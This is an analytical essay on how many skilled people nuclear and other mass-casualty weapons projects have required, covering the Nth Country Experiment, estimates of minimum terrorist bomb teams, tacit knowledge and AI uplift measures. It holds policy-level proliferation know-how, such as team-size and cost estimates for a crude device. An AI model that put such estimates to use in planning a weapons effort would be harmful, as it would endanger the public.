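# How Many Skilled People Major Weapons Have Required, and What AI Could Add

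## What counts as a skilled person in a weapons project

Researchers who study nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, have long asked how many skilled people a nuclear weapon requires. Analysts ask the same about biological and chemical weapons and the most damaging cyber weapons. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question more pressing, because a system that advises as well as an expert might replace some of those people.

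The number of people a nuclear weapon requires depends on whether the count covers only the design work or the whole project. In the 1960s, three young physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California produced a credible design for an atomic bomb using only unclassified sources. The work took "three man years", according to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs during the Second World War, employed 125,310 people at its peak in 1944, according to the project's own personnel report, cited in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013).

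### What each figure counts

The three physicists were a core team, meaning the people whose specialist judgement a weapons project could not do without. Everyone else on a project, including technicians, plant operators, builders and guards, belongs to the supporting workforce. Nearly all of the 125,310 people were supporting workers. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, employed so few of them that it is barely visible on Wellerstein's chart of employment by site.

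The line between the two groups is hard to draw. Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 fully skilled weapon designers, and that the national laboratories needed roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into one. Dennis adds that the work also depended on the skills of the people who machined the materials and assembled the weapons. Some machinists therefore belong in the core team, and counting only physicists would understate its size.

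The usual unit for effort is the person-year, one person working full time for one year. Two builders who spend six months on a house extension put in one person-year between them. The unit is useful for comparing projects, but it does not account for differences between workers. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done what the Livermore three did, the veteran designer James Frank suggested that they could not, because the laboratory chose its recruits strictly and these three ranked in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. A project's total in person-years also leaves out earlier training, which came to about 500 person-years for the 50 Cold War designers, by Dennis's figures.

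A working weapon takes more than a design. The Livermore physicists finished with documents and a "hypothetical test", but they had no fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium that every nuclear weapon needs, however good its design. Their report estimated that the plants to make it would cost about $60 million, plus around $10 million a year to run, including the salaries of several hundred people. Including the people who make the material therefore raises the count from three to several hundred, without counting any builders.

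The National Security Archive calls access to fissile material the most significant barrier to nuclear proliferation. That makes it the bottleneck, the requirement that stops a project even when all the others are met. The number of experts matters a great deal when expertise is the bottleneck, but adding experts, human or artificial, may change very little when the bottleneck is something else.

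A first success also differs from a later repetition. The wartime scientists did not know whether a bomb was possible, while the Livermore three did know and had two decades of published physics to read. A second team seems to need far fewer people than the first to produce a paper design, but the advantage is less clear for actual weapons. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945, and Soviet designers set out to copy it. Mackenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that the copy took four years, slightly longer than the original. War damage explains part of the delay, because the Soviet Union had to build a plutonium industry in a ruined country. But the first two tests also failed at Livermore, founded in 1952 as the second American weapons laboratory, even though its designers could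 read everything Los Alamos had written down, Dennis reports. They had chosen to depart from the Los Alamos designs, so the failures do not show that a faithful copy would have failed too.

### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in the hands

Mackenzie and Spinardi, two researchers at the University of Edinburgh, attribute much of this to the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) quotes their definitions. Explicit knowledge is "information or instructions that can be formulated in words or symbols", such as a bus timetable, so people can store it, copy it and send it to strangers. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. Most cyclists, for example, could not explain how they keep their balance, and children don't learn to ride from a list of instructions. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea,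 wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

People gain tacit knowledge by practising, or by working beside someone who already has it. Dennis gives the example of the cyclotron, an early machine for accelerating particles. The inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but laboratories elsewhere often could not build one until they hired someone from Berkeley.

How much tacit knowledge matters for counting experts is disputed. Dennis thinks that lacking it makes a determined state's programme fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer, but does not stop it. Carrigan's account of Iran's enrichment programme is consistent with this: the engineers had plenty of documents, lost a number of machines to a small handling error, and worked out the cause themselves, probably losing some weeks. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase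 Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and challenge the importance of tacit knowledge in biological weapons development. They warn that safety assessments that rely on it may create a false sense of security.

The tacit knowledge a task requires also changes over time. Dennis describes a now routine method for copying DNA that, in its early days, worked in a laboratory only if one technician there had "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine, and today a laboratory buys the machine and trains people to use it, so the task requires fewer specially gifted people. A staff figure from 1945 or 1985 therefore does not carry over unchanged to the present, even for the same task.

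### The number used and the number needed

For judging risk, the smallest team that could have succeeded is a more useful number than how many people a project used, but historical records don't show it. If a project with a core team of 100 succeeded, the minimum under those conditions was at most 100 such people. If a team of ten failed, that doesn't prove the work needed more than ten, because a different ten, or the same ten with more money, more time or better leadership, might have succeeded. The minimum also depends on circumstances, since a team with more time or better equipment can succeed with fewer people.

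There is good reason to think the ceiling is often too high. Dennis notes that the Americans ran their wartime programme in the mistaken belief that they were racing Germany. A state that thinks it is in a race will pay for speed and hire people in case they prove useful, and it has no reason to find out how few it needs. Measurements of such overstaffing are hard to find, so its size is a matter of judgement. Even Mackenzie and Spinardi, who stress the difficulty of the work more than most, say their research does not rule out the possibility that people willing to take short cuts could build a crude device fairly quickly.

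Experts guessing in advance have erred in the other direction, by underestimating the work. The physicist Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi, the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had not taken seriously. This history is a reason for some suspicion of confident claims that a handful of clever people would be enough, particularly when those people make the claim themselves.

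### Gaps and distortions in the record

Even the number of people a project used is often uncertain. The Manhattan Project is among the best documented weapons programmes, yet its size depends on the method of counting. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, but Wellerstein finds over 600,000 hires in all, because workers at the big sites kept leaving and being replaced. Four people who held one job in turn count as four hires, although the work needed only one of them at a time. For Los Alamos, Wellerstein reads the chart as showing a couple of thousand people at most, while Mackenzie and Spinardi give "several thousand". Since historians differ this much over a famous laboratory, figures for a covert programme that kept poor staff lists, or destroyed them, need wide margins of error.

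Secrecy hides much of the remaining evidence. Government reviewers cut the main conclusions, the bibliography and the technical appendices from the Livermore physicists' report before releasing it. The cuts are understandable, but they prevent outsiders from checking how complete the design was. Biological weapons are even less well documented. According to a survey from the National Defense University in Washington, much of their history remains unknown, in some cases because officials deliberately destroyed the records, and in others because the evidence is classified or no scholar has studied it. Even access to secret information does not guarantee a good estimate. Dennis thinks intelligence agencies misread Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they did not understand how skilled its staff were.

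Small groups pose a different problem, because those that fail quietly leave no trace. Suppose that ten groups attempt something, one succeeds, and six of the nine failures go unnoticed. The record would then contain one success in four attempts, when the true rate was one in ten. Missing failures therefore make small groups look more capable than they are. A plot that police break up in its first month can have the opposite effect, because it is recorded as a failure even though nobody knows how it would have ended.

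The record of attempts to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons leaves out real attempts and includes some that never happened. Researchers at START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, have tried to correct it. Binder (2025) describes a database of 593 events between 1990 and 2024 in which non-state groups or individuals used or pursued CBRN weapons, with a companion database on the education and experience of the people involved. START's *Global CBRN Data Suite and Portal* (2025) reports that these people generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, and suggests that abandoned and failed plots may reveal more about terrorist capabilities than successful attacks do. START also says that most older collections treated every source as equally reliable and made little effort to confirm that an event had taken place. Carus (2015),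 in *The History of Biological Weapons Use*, likewise found that some supposed uses of biological weapons never happened or rest on poor evidence.

### Why the number matters for AI

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2024) says that only a small share of people have the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and that even fewer would also want to. If an AI system could act as the expert adviser, anyone with access to it would in effect have that expertise.

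Rough arithmetic shows how strong the effect could be. The same work cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people have the skill for one demanding task in virology, and describes the source of that estimate as relatively worried about the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million is willing to commit mass murder. The expected number of willing people among 30,000 experts is then 0.03, so there are probably none. If a machine gave the same skill to 100 million people, the expected number would be 100.

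Even the 0.03 may be too high. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, argues that ability and motive may be negatively correlated, because someone with a doctorate in molecular biology tends to have a disciplined temperament, a promising career and a lot to lose. He worries that AI would break this link by raising people who have the motive to the level of people who have the skill. He thinks the best objection is that a process lasting months may demand more patience than most disturbed individuals have. But he considers that flimsy protection, since it would take only one case in which someone had both the motive and the means.

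This arithmetic assumes that one skilled person is enough. If a weapon needs a core team of three, a willing expert has to find two more, and hardly any exist. An AI adviser that could do the work of those two would remove an obstacle that has probably mattered a good deal. If the weapon needs dozens of people with years of shared practice, plus a plant with several hundred staff, the same adviser would supply only part of what is missing. How dangerous a given AI system is therefore depends on how many skilled people a weapon requires, which the historical record shows only roughly.

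Uplift is the amount by which AI raises a person's or group's chance of success. If four in ten home cooks can make a soufflé rise with a cookbook, and six in ten can with a chef on the telephone, the chef's uplift is 20 percentage points. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) criticises the inconsistent use of the word across organisations. The research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks. When OpenAI uses the word at all, it has meant improvement from one model version to the next.

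*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes dividing performance with AI by performance without it, which gives a ratio of 1.5 in the cooks' case. A ratio makes different tasks easy to compare, but it doesn't show the starting point. A rise from 1% to 3% and a rise from 30% to 90% both give a ratio of 3, though the second is far more alarming. The ratio is also undefined for people who had no chance on their own, because it divides by zero. Those are often the people of most concern, namely novices, who have a general education but no training in the field.

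AI companies also consider novices in the rules they set for themselves. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, defined in advance, at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace sketches one for a user with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months. A system crosses the threshold if its advice gives that user roughly a one-in-ten chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Nobody can run that test directly, so researchers set harmless tasks of similar difficulty, some of them in a wet lab, where people do biological work by hand.

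It is not settled whether novices are the right people to watch. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing debate over whether harmful AI capabilities mainly help people who already have expertise or bring in people who have none. Helping experts would reduce the person-years a project takes, while bringing in novices would increase the number of people who could attempt one.

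## The view that a few capable scientists are enough

Some physicists and security analysts believe that a handful of able scientists could design a nuclear weapon, and that a group not much larger could build a crude one if it already had the fissile material. They generally accept that a small group could not produce the material.

The case for this view begins with the fact that the greatest uncertainty, whether a bomb would work, disappeared in 1945. General Leslie Groves, the director of the Manhattan Project, testified that year that the "big secret" was simply that "the thing went off" (quoted in Burr, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*).

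Even before that, small groups sometimes made quick progress. According to *Terrorist Nuclear Weapon Construction* (Bunn and Wier, 2006), Hans Bethe, one of the Manhattan Project's technical leaders, recalled that one scientist and two graduate students worked out the principles of one wartime design during a summer study at Berkeley. The physicist Luis Alvarez, a Nobel laureate, went much further and said that "even a high school kid could make a bomb in short order". James Moore, an analyst at Canada's Department of National Defence, calls that remark "utter nonsense" in *Nuclear Terrorism*, a review of two books on the threat.

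Remarks like these are weak evidence for the view. The best evidence is an experiment that Livermore ran in the 1960s, in which the three physicists produced their paper design.

### The Nth Country Experiment

American officials at the time worried about the "Nth country", the next state to acquire the bomb. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 by the 1970s. Managers at Livermore wanted to know whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" and limited to unclassified technology could produce a credible design (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019).

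The laboratory began the experiment in the spring of 1964 with two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson from Berkeley and David Pipkorn from the University of Illinois. Robert Selden, from the University of Wisconsin, joined them in March 1965. The National Security Archive says Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History says he quit after a few months and Selden replaced him. If the museum is right, two people did nearly all the work.

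The physicists had to design a weapon that had a "militarily significant" explosive power and that a small state could build in small numbers to strengthen its position in foreign relations. They could use only open literature and had to avoid any contact with classified information. An informal committee of laboratory staff followed their progress, but the two sides could communicate only in writing. James Frank, who edited the project's report, explained that the managers feared leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Such a reaction from an experienced designer could have saved the physicists months on a wrong track, and an Nth country would have had no experienced designers to react to its work.

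They did receive security clearances, because American law treated any weapon design as secret from the moment it existed. Without clearances, the three could not lawfully have read their own work.

The laboratory expected the job to take a year because Dobson and Pipkorn held one-year posts, and it reappointed them when the year ended. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final draft report in December 1966. The hypothetical test followed in April 1967. A State Department notice among the documents released in January 2025 describes the physicists as "working part-time", which is consistent with the total of three person-years, or little more than one physicist working full time from spring 1964 to the end of 1966.

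The physicists acknowledged that they could have finished a different design much sooner. They chose theirs partly because it was a more challenging and "hence appealing" problem. F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, who reviewed the work for the laboratory, observed that this choice was logical for a scientist, but that a government might care more about quick results.

Dobson and Selden then spent months presenting the work to officials, including staff at the CIA, the State Department and Los Alamos. They did not learn whether the design would have worked until after their last presentation at Livermore. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank told them the device, if built, would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Stober (2003), in *No Experience Necessary*, concluded that three young researchers with no nuclear knowledge had shown that they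 could design a working atom bomb.

### How much the experiment proves

The laboratory's written critique is less favorable than Frank's remark. Eby and Germain checked the design with computer programs that the three physicists did not have, and their results disagreed with two of the physicists' figures. They also wrote that "confidence in the expected yield" (the explosive power) "is unwarranted". Parts of the report were cut before its release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the disagreement was small or fatal to the design.

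Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the Nth Country Experiment*, concluded from this that "we have no evidence that it was a success", though he did not claim it was a failure. He suspected that the device would have produced a few kilotons at most, if it exploded at all. (A kiloton is the force of a thousand tons of conventional explosive, and the Hiroshima bomb produced about 15.) He gave little weight to Frank's comment because it was an old memory and "the same order of magnitude" could mean almost anything.

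The documents released in 2025 weaken that conclusion somewhat. They include Livermore's record of the briefings, in which Frank told audiences that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified: that the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and that it was a success. The State Department's notice also called the design "workable". So the favourable verdict dates from the 1960s and does not depend on what Dobson remembered in 2003. But Frank was close to the project, and he may have meant only that the design was credible, which was the stated goal. It now seems more likely than not that the device would have exploded with some force, though how much is still unknown.

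The experiment concerned states, so a weak explosion would have counted as a failure, but a terrorist group might be satisfied with one. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos physicist who warned of nuclear terrorism in the 1970s, argued that even a device of less than a kiloton could kill a great many people. Wellerstein accepts the point but thinks it makes the experiment less relevant, because a group willing to accept a weak explosion would have made different choices from the start.

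The ability of the three is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a country with a few good universities could probably find three people of the same standard. Frank cited their top-quarter ranking and the laboratory's demand for a "demonstrated ability for independent research" in its postdoctoral recruits, but a quarter of all American physics doctorates is a large pool. A secret group that can recruit only from its own sympathisers would find it much harder to find three such people.

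The figure of three person-years also leaves out the help the three got from the laboratory. It gave them computer time and other unclassified technical support, and its staff spent time supervising and reviewing their work. An Nth country would have to provide all this itself. Wellerstein doubts that three new physics graduates have the mix of skills to produce a design they could rely on, but he thinks three physicists who were more senior and had some engineering and chemistry might be "a different story". If he is right, the team's mix of skills matters more than whether it has three members or six.

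Most importantly, the physicists never built the device. They believed they had included enough detail for a machine shop to make it, but no machine shop tried. Frank told his audiences that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to pass on than blueprints, which is the objection from tacit knowledge. The project's report also assumed that a state would support the designers with a laboratory and a factory complex able to make five to ten weapons a year. C. R. Henry, who prepared the cost estimates, identified the production of fissile material, with its several hundred staff, as the major expense. The three designers were therefore a small part of a project that, on the experiment's own assumptions, would employ hundreds.

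Student designs are even weaker evidence. In 1977 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, spent five months designing a bomb from public sources for a thesis. The government classified the thesis, and Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense, reports that the university's physicists thought the design would work. Moore compares this with Iraq's professional weapon scientists, who needed several years to reach a workable design of the same general type. Either Phillips was far more gifted than all of them, or the thesis set out broad principles without the engineering, or it was wrong. Moore thinks the first explanation is the least likely, and that seems right.

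### Estimates of the smallest team

Several experts have tried to estimate how many people it would take to build a device as well as design it. All of them assumed that the fissile material was already in hand or for sale.

In 1977 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on scientific questions, estimated that a government that wanted weapons of predictable power would need more than a dozen well-trained and very competent people from several fields. They would take about two years and spend a few tens of millions of dollars. The estimate assumed that the country already had a modest scientific and technical base. The office added that success would depend more on the strengths of the particular people than on the country's level of technology.

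The office also estimated that a small private group would need at least two people to build one crude device: a researcher who could learn what was needed from publications in a range of disciplines, and a technician with broad practical skills. The project would cost well under a million dollars. The office said only that such a group "could possibly" succeed. Its members would probably be unable to predict the power of the explosion, they might produce nothing at all, and a careless one might die. Much of the gap between two people and more than a dozen therefore comes from how reliable the result has to be.

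Former weapon designers gave a higher minimum in the 1980s. J. Carson Mark, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos for nearly three decades, wrote a paper on the subject with Taylor and three other veterans of the American programme. Moore reports that they thought the team would need at least three or four specialists, and probably more, because no one person could master all the fields involved. They noted that publicly available sketches showed only general principles, so the team would have to prepare its own detailed drawings before making any parts. Its members would also have to be willing to take part, although money or threats might persuade some people who did not share the group's cause.

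Two books from the mid-2000s, one by Allison and one by Charles Ferguson, William Potter and colleagues, give a figure of about a dozen specialists working for roughly a year. In *The Bomb in the Backyard*, Lewis and Zimmerman (2006) imagined a larger team of 19 technically trained people, divided among physics, engineering, procurement and several other specialities, who also took a year. Peter Zimmerman had been chief scientist of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and Jeffrey Lewis founded a well-known arms control website. Waterman (2006), in *No Real Terror A-Bomb Threat*, points out that 19 was also the number of hijackers on 11 September 2001. The figure may therefore be more an illustration than a calculated minimum.

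Lewis and Zimmerman put the cost at under $10 million, and their itemised budget came to about $5.4 million, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The price of the uranium is probably the least reliable entry in that budget. Their article opens with a 1993 meeting where a Sudanese officer offered Osama bin Laden's aides weapons-grade uranium for $1.5 million, and the aides agreed to buy it. Moore describes what appears to be the same deal. In his account, the material was low-grade reactor fuel, useless for a bomb, and al-Qaeda's chief buyer lacked the scientific training to tell the difference.

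The estimates rose from two people in 1977 to 19 in 2006, although bomb-building did not become harder and the amount of published information grew over that period. They differ because they were based on different standards of success and different guesses about how many skills one person could cover. Both members of a two-person team would have to be unusually versatile, because they could not split the work among people who are each competent at one thing, as a team of 19 could. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control expert at the University of Maryland, thought that even 19 was too few for ordinary specialists. He called the scenario "super-optimistic" and told Waterman that, with a team that small, each of a dozen or more fields would require someone with "the absolute optimal skills".

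### Could terrorists do it?

These estimates matter most in the long debate over whether terrorists could build a nuclear device, since a state can usually employ more than the minimum number of skilled people. For Popular Science's *Can Terrorists Build the Bomb?* (2005), a reporter interviewed more than a dozen experts on nuclear arms, and almost all thought that assembling a crude bomb would be extremely difficult but by no means impossible. People on both sides of the debate could accept that judgment, because it is consistent with a chance of one in ten or one in a million.

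The political scientist John Mueller, the best known of the sceptics, argues that the chance of a terrorist nuclear attack is tiny because so many things have to go right. He draws on work by Michael Levi, who divided such an attack into 20 steps. Failure at any step ends the project. Each step may be possible on its own, but the chance of completing all of them could approach zero, as Kwok summarises the argument in a University of Ottawa paper.

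A group with a 50% chance of success at each of 20 independent steps would complete all of them about once in a million attempts. But the result depends heavily on the chance of success at each step. At 90% per step, the group would succeed in about 12% of attempts, which is not negligible.

The steps are also unlikely to be independent. A group that recruits good physicists is probably also better than average at buying equipment and keeping secrets. Suppose that half of all groups are competent and pass each step 95% of the time, while the other half are hopeless and pass 5% of the time. The average chance at any one step is still 50%, but about 18% of groups would complete all 20 steps, compared with one in a million if the steps were independent. Nearly all of those groups would be competent. Groups can also sometimes repeat a failed step, provided the failure does not kill or expose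 them. Counting steps is therefore a good reason to doubt that an average terrorist group could build a bomb, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the most capable group could, and that is the group governments worry about.

In a 2018 essay for NDU Press, by contrast, Allison borrows the investor Warren Buffett's argument that if the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack is 10% a year and stays there for 50 years, an attack becomes almost certain. The arithmetic is correct, but the 10% is an assumption. If it had been right since September 2001, the chance of getting through the following 25 years without an attack would have been only about 7%. A yearly risk of 1% or less fits the record far better. In 2005 Allison was taking small bets that terrorists would detonate a nuclear bomb in an American city within a decade, and the decade passed without one. Published expert estimates of the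 yearly risk have ranged from one in three billion to more than one in two, too widely to offer much guidance.

### Finding the specialists

Moore raises a more concrete objection, about recruitment. He complains that writers on nuclear terrorism ignore much of the difficulty by assuming a "technically competent" group. The people such a group can attract may have the right degrees without the right abilities. He cites a RAND study of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum had recruited more than 300 scientists, many times the personnel that any of the minimum estimates required, but many of them were second-rate people whose careers had stalled. The cult also had a nuclear project, which Leitenberg described to Waterman as "a shambles".

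The evidence on al-Qaeda is more mixed. Bunn, Malin and colleagues (2016) report in *Preventing Nuclear Terrorism* that a special CIA team found a focused nuclear weapons programme whose head reported directly to bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri. Bin Laden and al-Zawahiri had met two Pakistani nuclear scientists in the weeks before the September 2001 attacks, and the programme had got as far as crude but sensible tests with conventional explosives. Moore answers that, according to RAND, the more senior of the two scientists probably lacked the specialised knowledge to build a weapon. He may therefore not have belonged in the core team, even though he was a nuclear scientist.

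Papers recovered in Afghanistan after the American invasion support both readings. The physicist David Albright examined a long handwritten essay on nuclear weapons and found parts of it relatively sophisticated and others "remarkably inaccurate or naive". He still thought that al-Qaeda would probably have succeeded if it had kept its power in Afghanistan for several more years. The group's spending suggests that the work was a lower priority. Mueller gives a figure of $2,000 to $4,000 for all its research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons. That is less than a thousandth of the budget Lewis and Zimmerman drew up. The figure is hard to reconcile with a focused programme, though it may cover only part of what the group spent.

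Lewis and Zimmerman acknowledged that there was no evidence that any terrorist group had the necessary expertise. They wrote that bin Laden "perhaps has yet to find his Robert Oppenheimer", referring to the physicist who led Los Alamos.

### The material as the bottleneck

Matthew Bunn and Anthony Wier, two Harvard researchers, think sceptics misjudge which part of making a nuclear weapon is hardest. They cite the US Department of Defense, which has estimated that producing the fissile material accounts for 90% of the overall difficulty, and they consider it "virtually inconceivable" that terrorists could do that part themselves. One critic argued that if Iraq could not produce a bomb with all its resources and experts, a small terrorist group could hardly find it easier. Bunn and Wier reply that Iraq spent its billions mainly on trying to produce fissile material, so its failure is little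 guide to the prospects of a group that steals the material or buys it from a thief.

They also say the sceptics confuse the weapons that armed forces want with the single device that would satisfy a terrorist. A military weapon must be safe to store, reliable, and efficient enough for an aircraft or missile to carry. Much of the expertise in a national programme goes into meeting those demands, so a group that ignored them could manage with fewer experts. This is a strong argument that the core team could be smaller, but it leaves open how much smaller.

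Bunn and Wier still rank a nuclear attack among the hardest that terrorists could attempt. They conclude that a capable and well-organised group with enough material "might well be able" to make a crude bomb. A year earlier, in *The Seven Myths of Nuclear Terrorism* (2005), they had gone a little further and said that a small, dedicated and resourceful group could do so "very plausibly". They did not claim in either paper that an ordinary group would succeed, so their view is closer to Moore's than the tone of the debate suggests. Moore also regards the material as the major obstacle, but he and they disagree about how much difficulty would remain once a group had it.

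They also differ over how likely a group is to get the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency had confirmed 18 cases of trafficking in weapons-usable material by the end of 2004. Moore added up the amounts and found that the total fell well short of what one bomb requires. Bunn and Wier ask how many thefts nobody detected. Robin Frost, a Canadian government analyst whom Moore quotes, dismisses such reasoning as sophistry because it treats a lack of evidence for a large black market as a sign of the smugglers' cunning. Frost is right that a lack of evidence doesn't show that such a market exists, but records of seizures cannot rule out a single undetected theft large enough for a bomb.

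Moore asks why, if building a device is so simple, terrorists have not done it. Al-Qaeda had a safe haven, money and time during the 1990s, but it attacked with airliners instead of waiting until it had a bomb. The question challenges the view that both the material and the expertise are easy to find. It is less of a problem for Bunn and Wier, since a shortage of material would explain the absence of a terrorist bomb even if a dozen specialists could build one. For the same reason, the absence does not show that a dozen are too few. No group is publicly known to have held enough material for a bomb, so nobody has tested the estimates of the minimum number of specialists.

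American intelligence agencies have long been closer to Bunn and Wier on this point. In the 1970s and 1980s, according to Bunn and colleagues, they judged that terrorists might well be able to make a crude bomb if they obtained the material, but that killing on that scale would not serve their aims. By late 2001, the agencies' view of terrorists' motives had changed far more than their view of the technical task. Within weeks of the September attacks, they assessed that a crude bomb was "well within" al-Qaeda's capabilities if it obtained the material.

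At its height in the mid-2010s, the Islamic State had more money, territory and recruits than al-Qaeda ever had, and it had shown that it could manage large projects over long periods. Bunn and colleagues found no public evidence that it had a significant nuclear weapons effort. They noted press reports that the group spent more than a year trying to buy "red mercury", a supposed bomb ingredient that swindlers have sold for decades and that a single competent nuclear physicist could have identified as fictitious.

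## The view that weapons need experienced organisations

Researchers who have interviewed weapons scientists at length tend to doubt that a few capable specialists are enough to make a weapon. They think that ability belongs to an organisation whose members have worked together for years and know much that they have never written down. If so, a dozen well-qualified strangers with a complete set of documents would still have most of their learning to do.

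The best-known case for this view is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that the world could, in a qualified sense, "uninvent" nuclear weapons, because the skill to design them would die out if nobody practised it. They drew on the wartime history of Los Alamos, interviews with nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories, and how the bomb spread to other countries. MacKenzie later republished the argument in *Knowing Machines*.

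### The argument from nuclear weapons

In May 1942, before he became director of Los Alamos, Robert Oppenheimer wrote that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could probably solve the theoretical problems of the atomic bomb. The first plan for the laboratory, from that autumn, had room for 38 scientists and assistants and five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000. It grew because the physicists had underestimated the engineering problems, and MacKenzie and Spinardi also mention a decision to purify plutonium on the site. Physicists already understood most of the relevant nuclear physics when the laboratory opened, and the time went into turning that knowledge into a working weapon.

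This history shows that knowing the physics was not enough, but it doesn't show that the missing knowledge was tacit. The physicists may have lacked explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this possibility but think the historical record is against it. They add, however, that historians of the project were not looking for the distinction between tacit and explicit knowledge.

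In the interviews, designers said that even their best computer programs were approximations, and that they relied on intuition to know when to trust them. One had tried to write a classified textbook on weapon design but found he couldn't, because the knowledge was "too dynamic". Even newcomers trained in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful. Senior colleagues reviewed every proposal, so the laboratory never depended on one person's judgement.

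One interviewee estimated that there were 80 good American designers at the peak, around 1976, and about 50 in the late 1980s. Another counted about 70 in the late 1980s. Dennis's figure of 50 for the height of the Cold War therefore looks too low for the peak years. Training 80 designers would have taken about 800 person-years instead of 500.

Weapons designers have an interest in saying that nobody can replace them. At the time, many of them were also arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, saying that their judgement depended on testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi have a good reply to the charge of self-interest: the minority who favoured a ban described the work in the same way, and so did the laboratories' computer specialists, who had every reason to praise their own programs. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees had worked on sophisticated weapons with small margins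 for error. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that cruder designs tolerate more error, so the interviews provide little evidence about the smallest team that could build a crude weapon.

The spread of the bomb is the third kind of evidence. If documents were enough, countries that had them should have moved quickly. Soviet scientists still had to repeat the calculations and experiments for themselves, even though the Soviet Union had far more than Klaus Fuchs's description. One Soviet physicist found about 10,000 pages of mostly American reports in the safes of the department that handled atomic espionage, according to *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb.

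Britain had experienced people as well as documents. More than twenty members of its wartime mission had worked at Los Alamos, and some of them compiled a working manual from memory, hoping to avoid "all the laborious Los Alamos work". The British bomb still took five years, compared with about three for the original. In 1944 officials had planned a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together, but by the start of 1952 more than 1,000 non-industrial staff were working on weapons alone. Missing know-how was only part of the reason for the delay. Britain also had less money for fissile material, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff.

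American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the design of a bomb that had already worked in a test. Pakistani scientists still took several years to master it. One official said that having the instructions for something doesn't mean you can make it on the first try.

MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design and production stopped for about two generations, a later group would have to reinvent the weapon, even if it had the old drawings. They saw a hint of this in the voluntary three-year pause in testing that began in 1958, when some senior designers left and younger ones came to trust their calculations more than their elders thought wise. Reinvention would still be easier than the original invention, because everyone would know that a bomb was possible and the civilian nuclear industry would have preserved some related skills. Scholars of disarmament still use the idea.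 Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists the erosion of tacit knowledge among the factors that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

### Hiring experts or training them

If skill passes mainly from person to person, a state that lacks it might hire people who have it. Western governments feared this when the Soviet Union's collapse left weapons scientists without work, and the United States funded peaceful projects to keep them at home. Carrigan reports that the mass exodus to hostile states never happened, although Libya, North Korea and Pakistan presumably needed the expertise. Many Soviet scientists did emigrate, but they went to the West.

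Carrigan found that states which built nuclear weapons, or came close, almost always relied on their own citizens rather than foreign recruits for every significant part of the work. They usually sent some of their first generation of nuclear scientists to foreign laboratories, often in the name of civilian energy, and then brought them home to build up the national programme. Five heads of South African laratories, for example, trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later led South Africa's Atomic Energy Board. Carrigan thinks governments were wrong to focus on scientists leaving Russia, because Russia was meanwhile training hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites.

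The pattern has exceptions. British scientists and refugees from Europe had central roles in the Manhattan Project. Dennis notes that Iran appears to have brought in a former Soviet weapons scientist to teach one specialised skill. Outsiders could easily miss a single teacher on a short contract, so programmes may have had more foreign help than the known cases show.

Even so, the finding suggests that the barrier differs greatly between groups. A state with good universities can train its own core team if it is willing to wait. A terrorist group can hardly send its members to a foreign national laboratory for several years, so it depends much more on the people it can attract.

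### Living organisms, teams and secrecy

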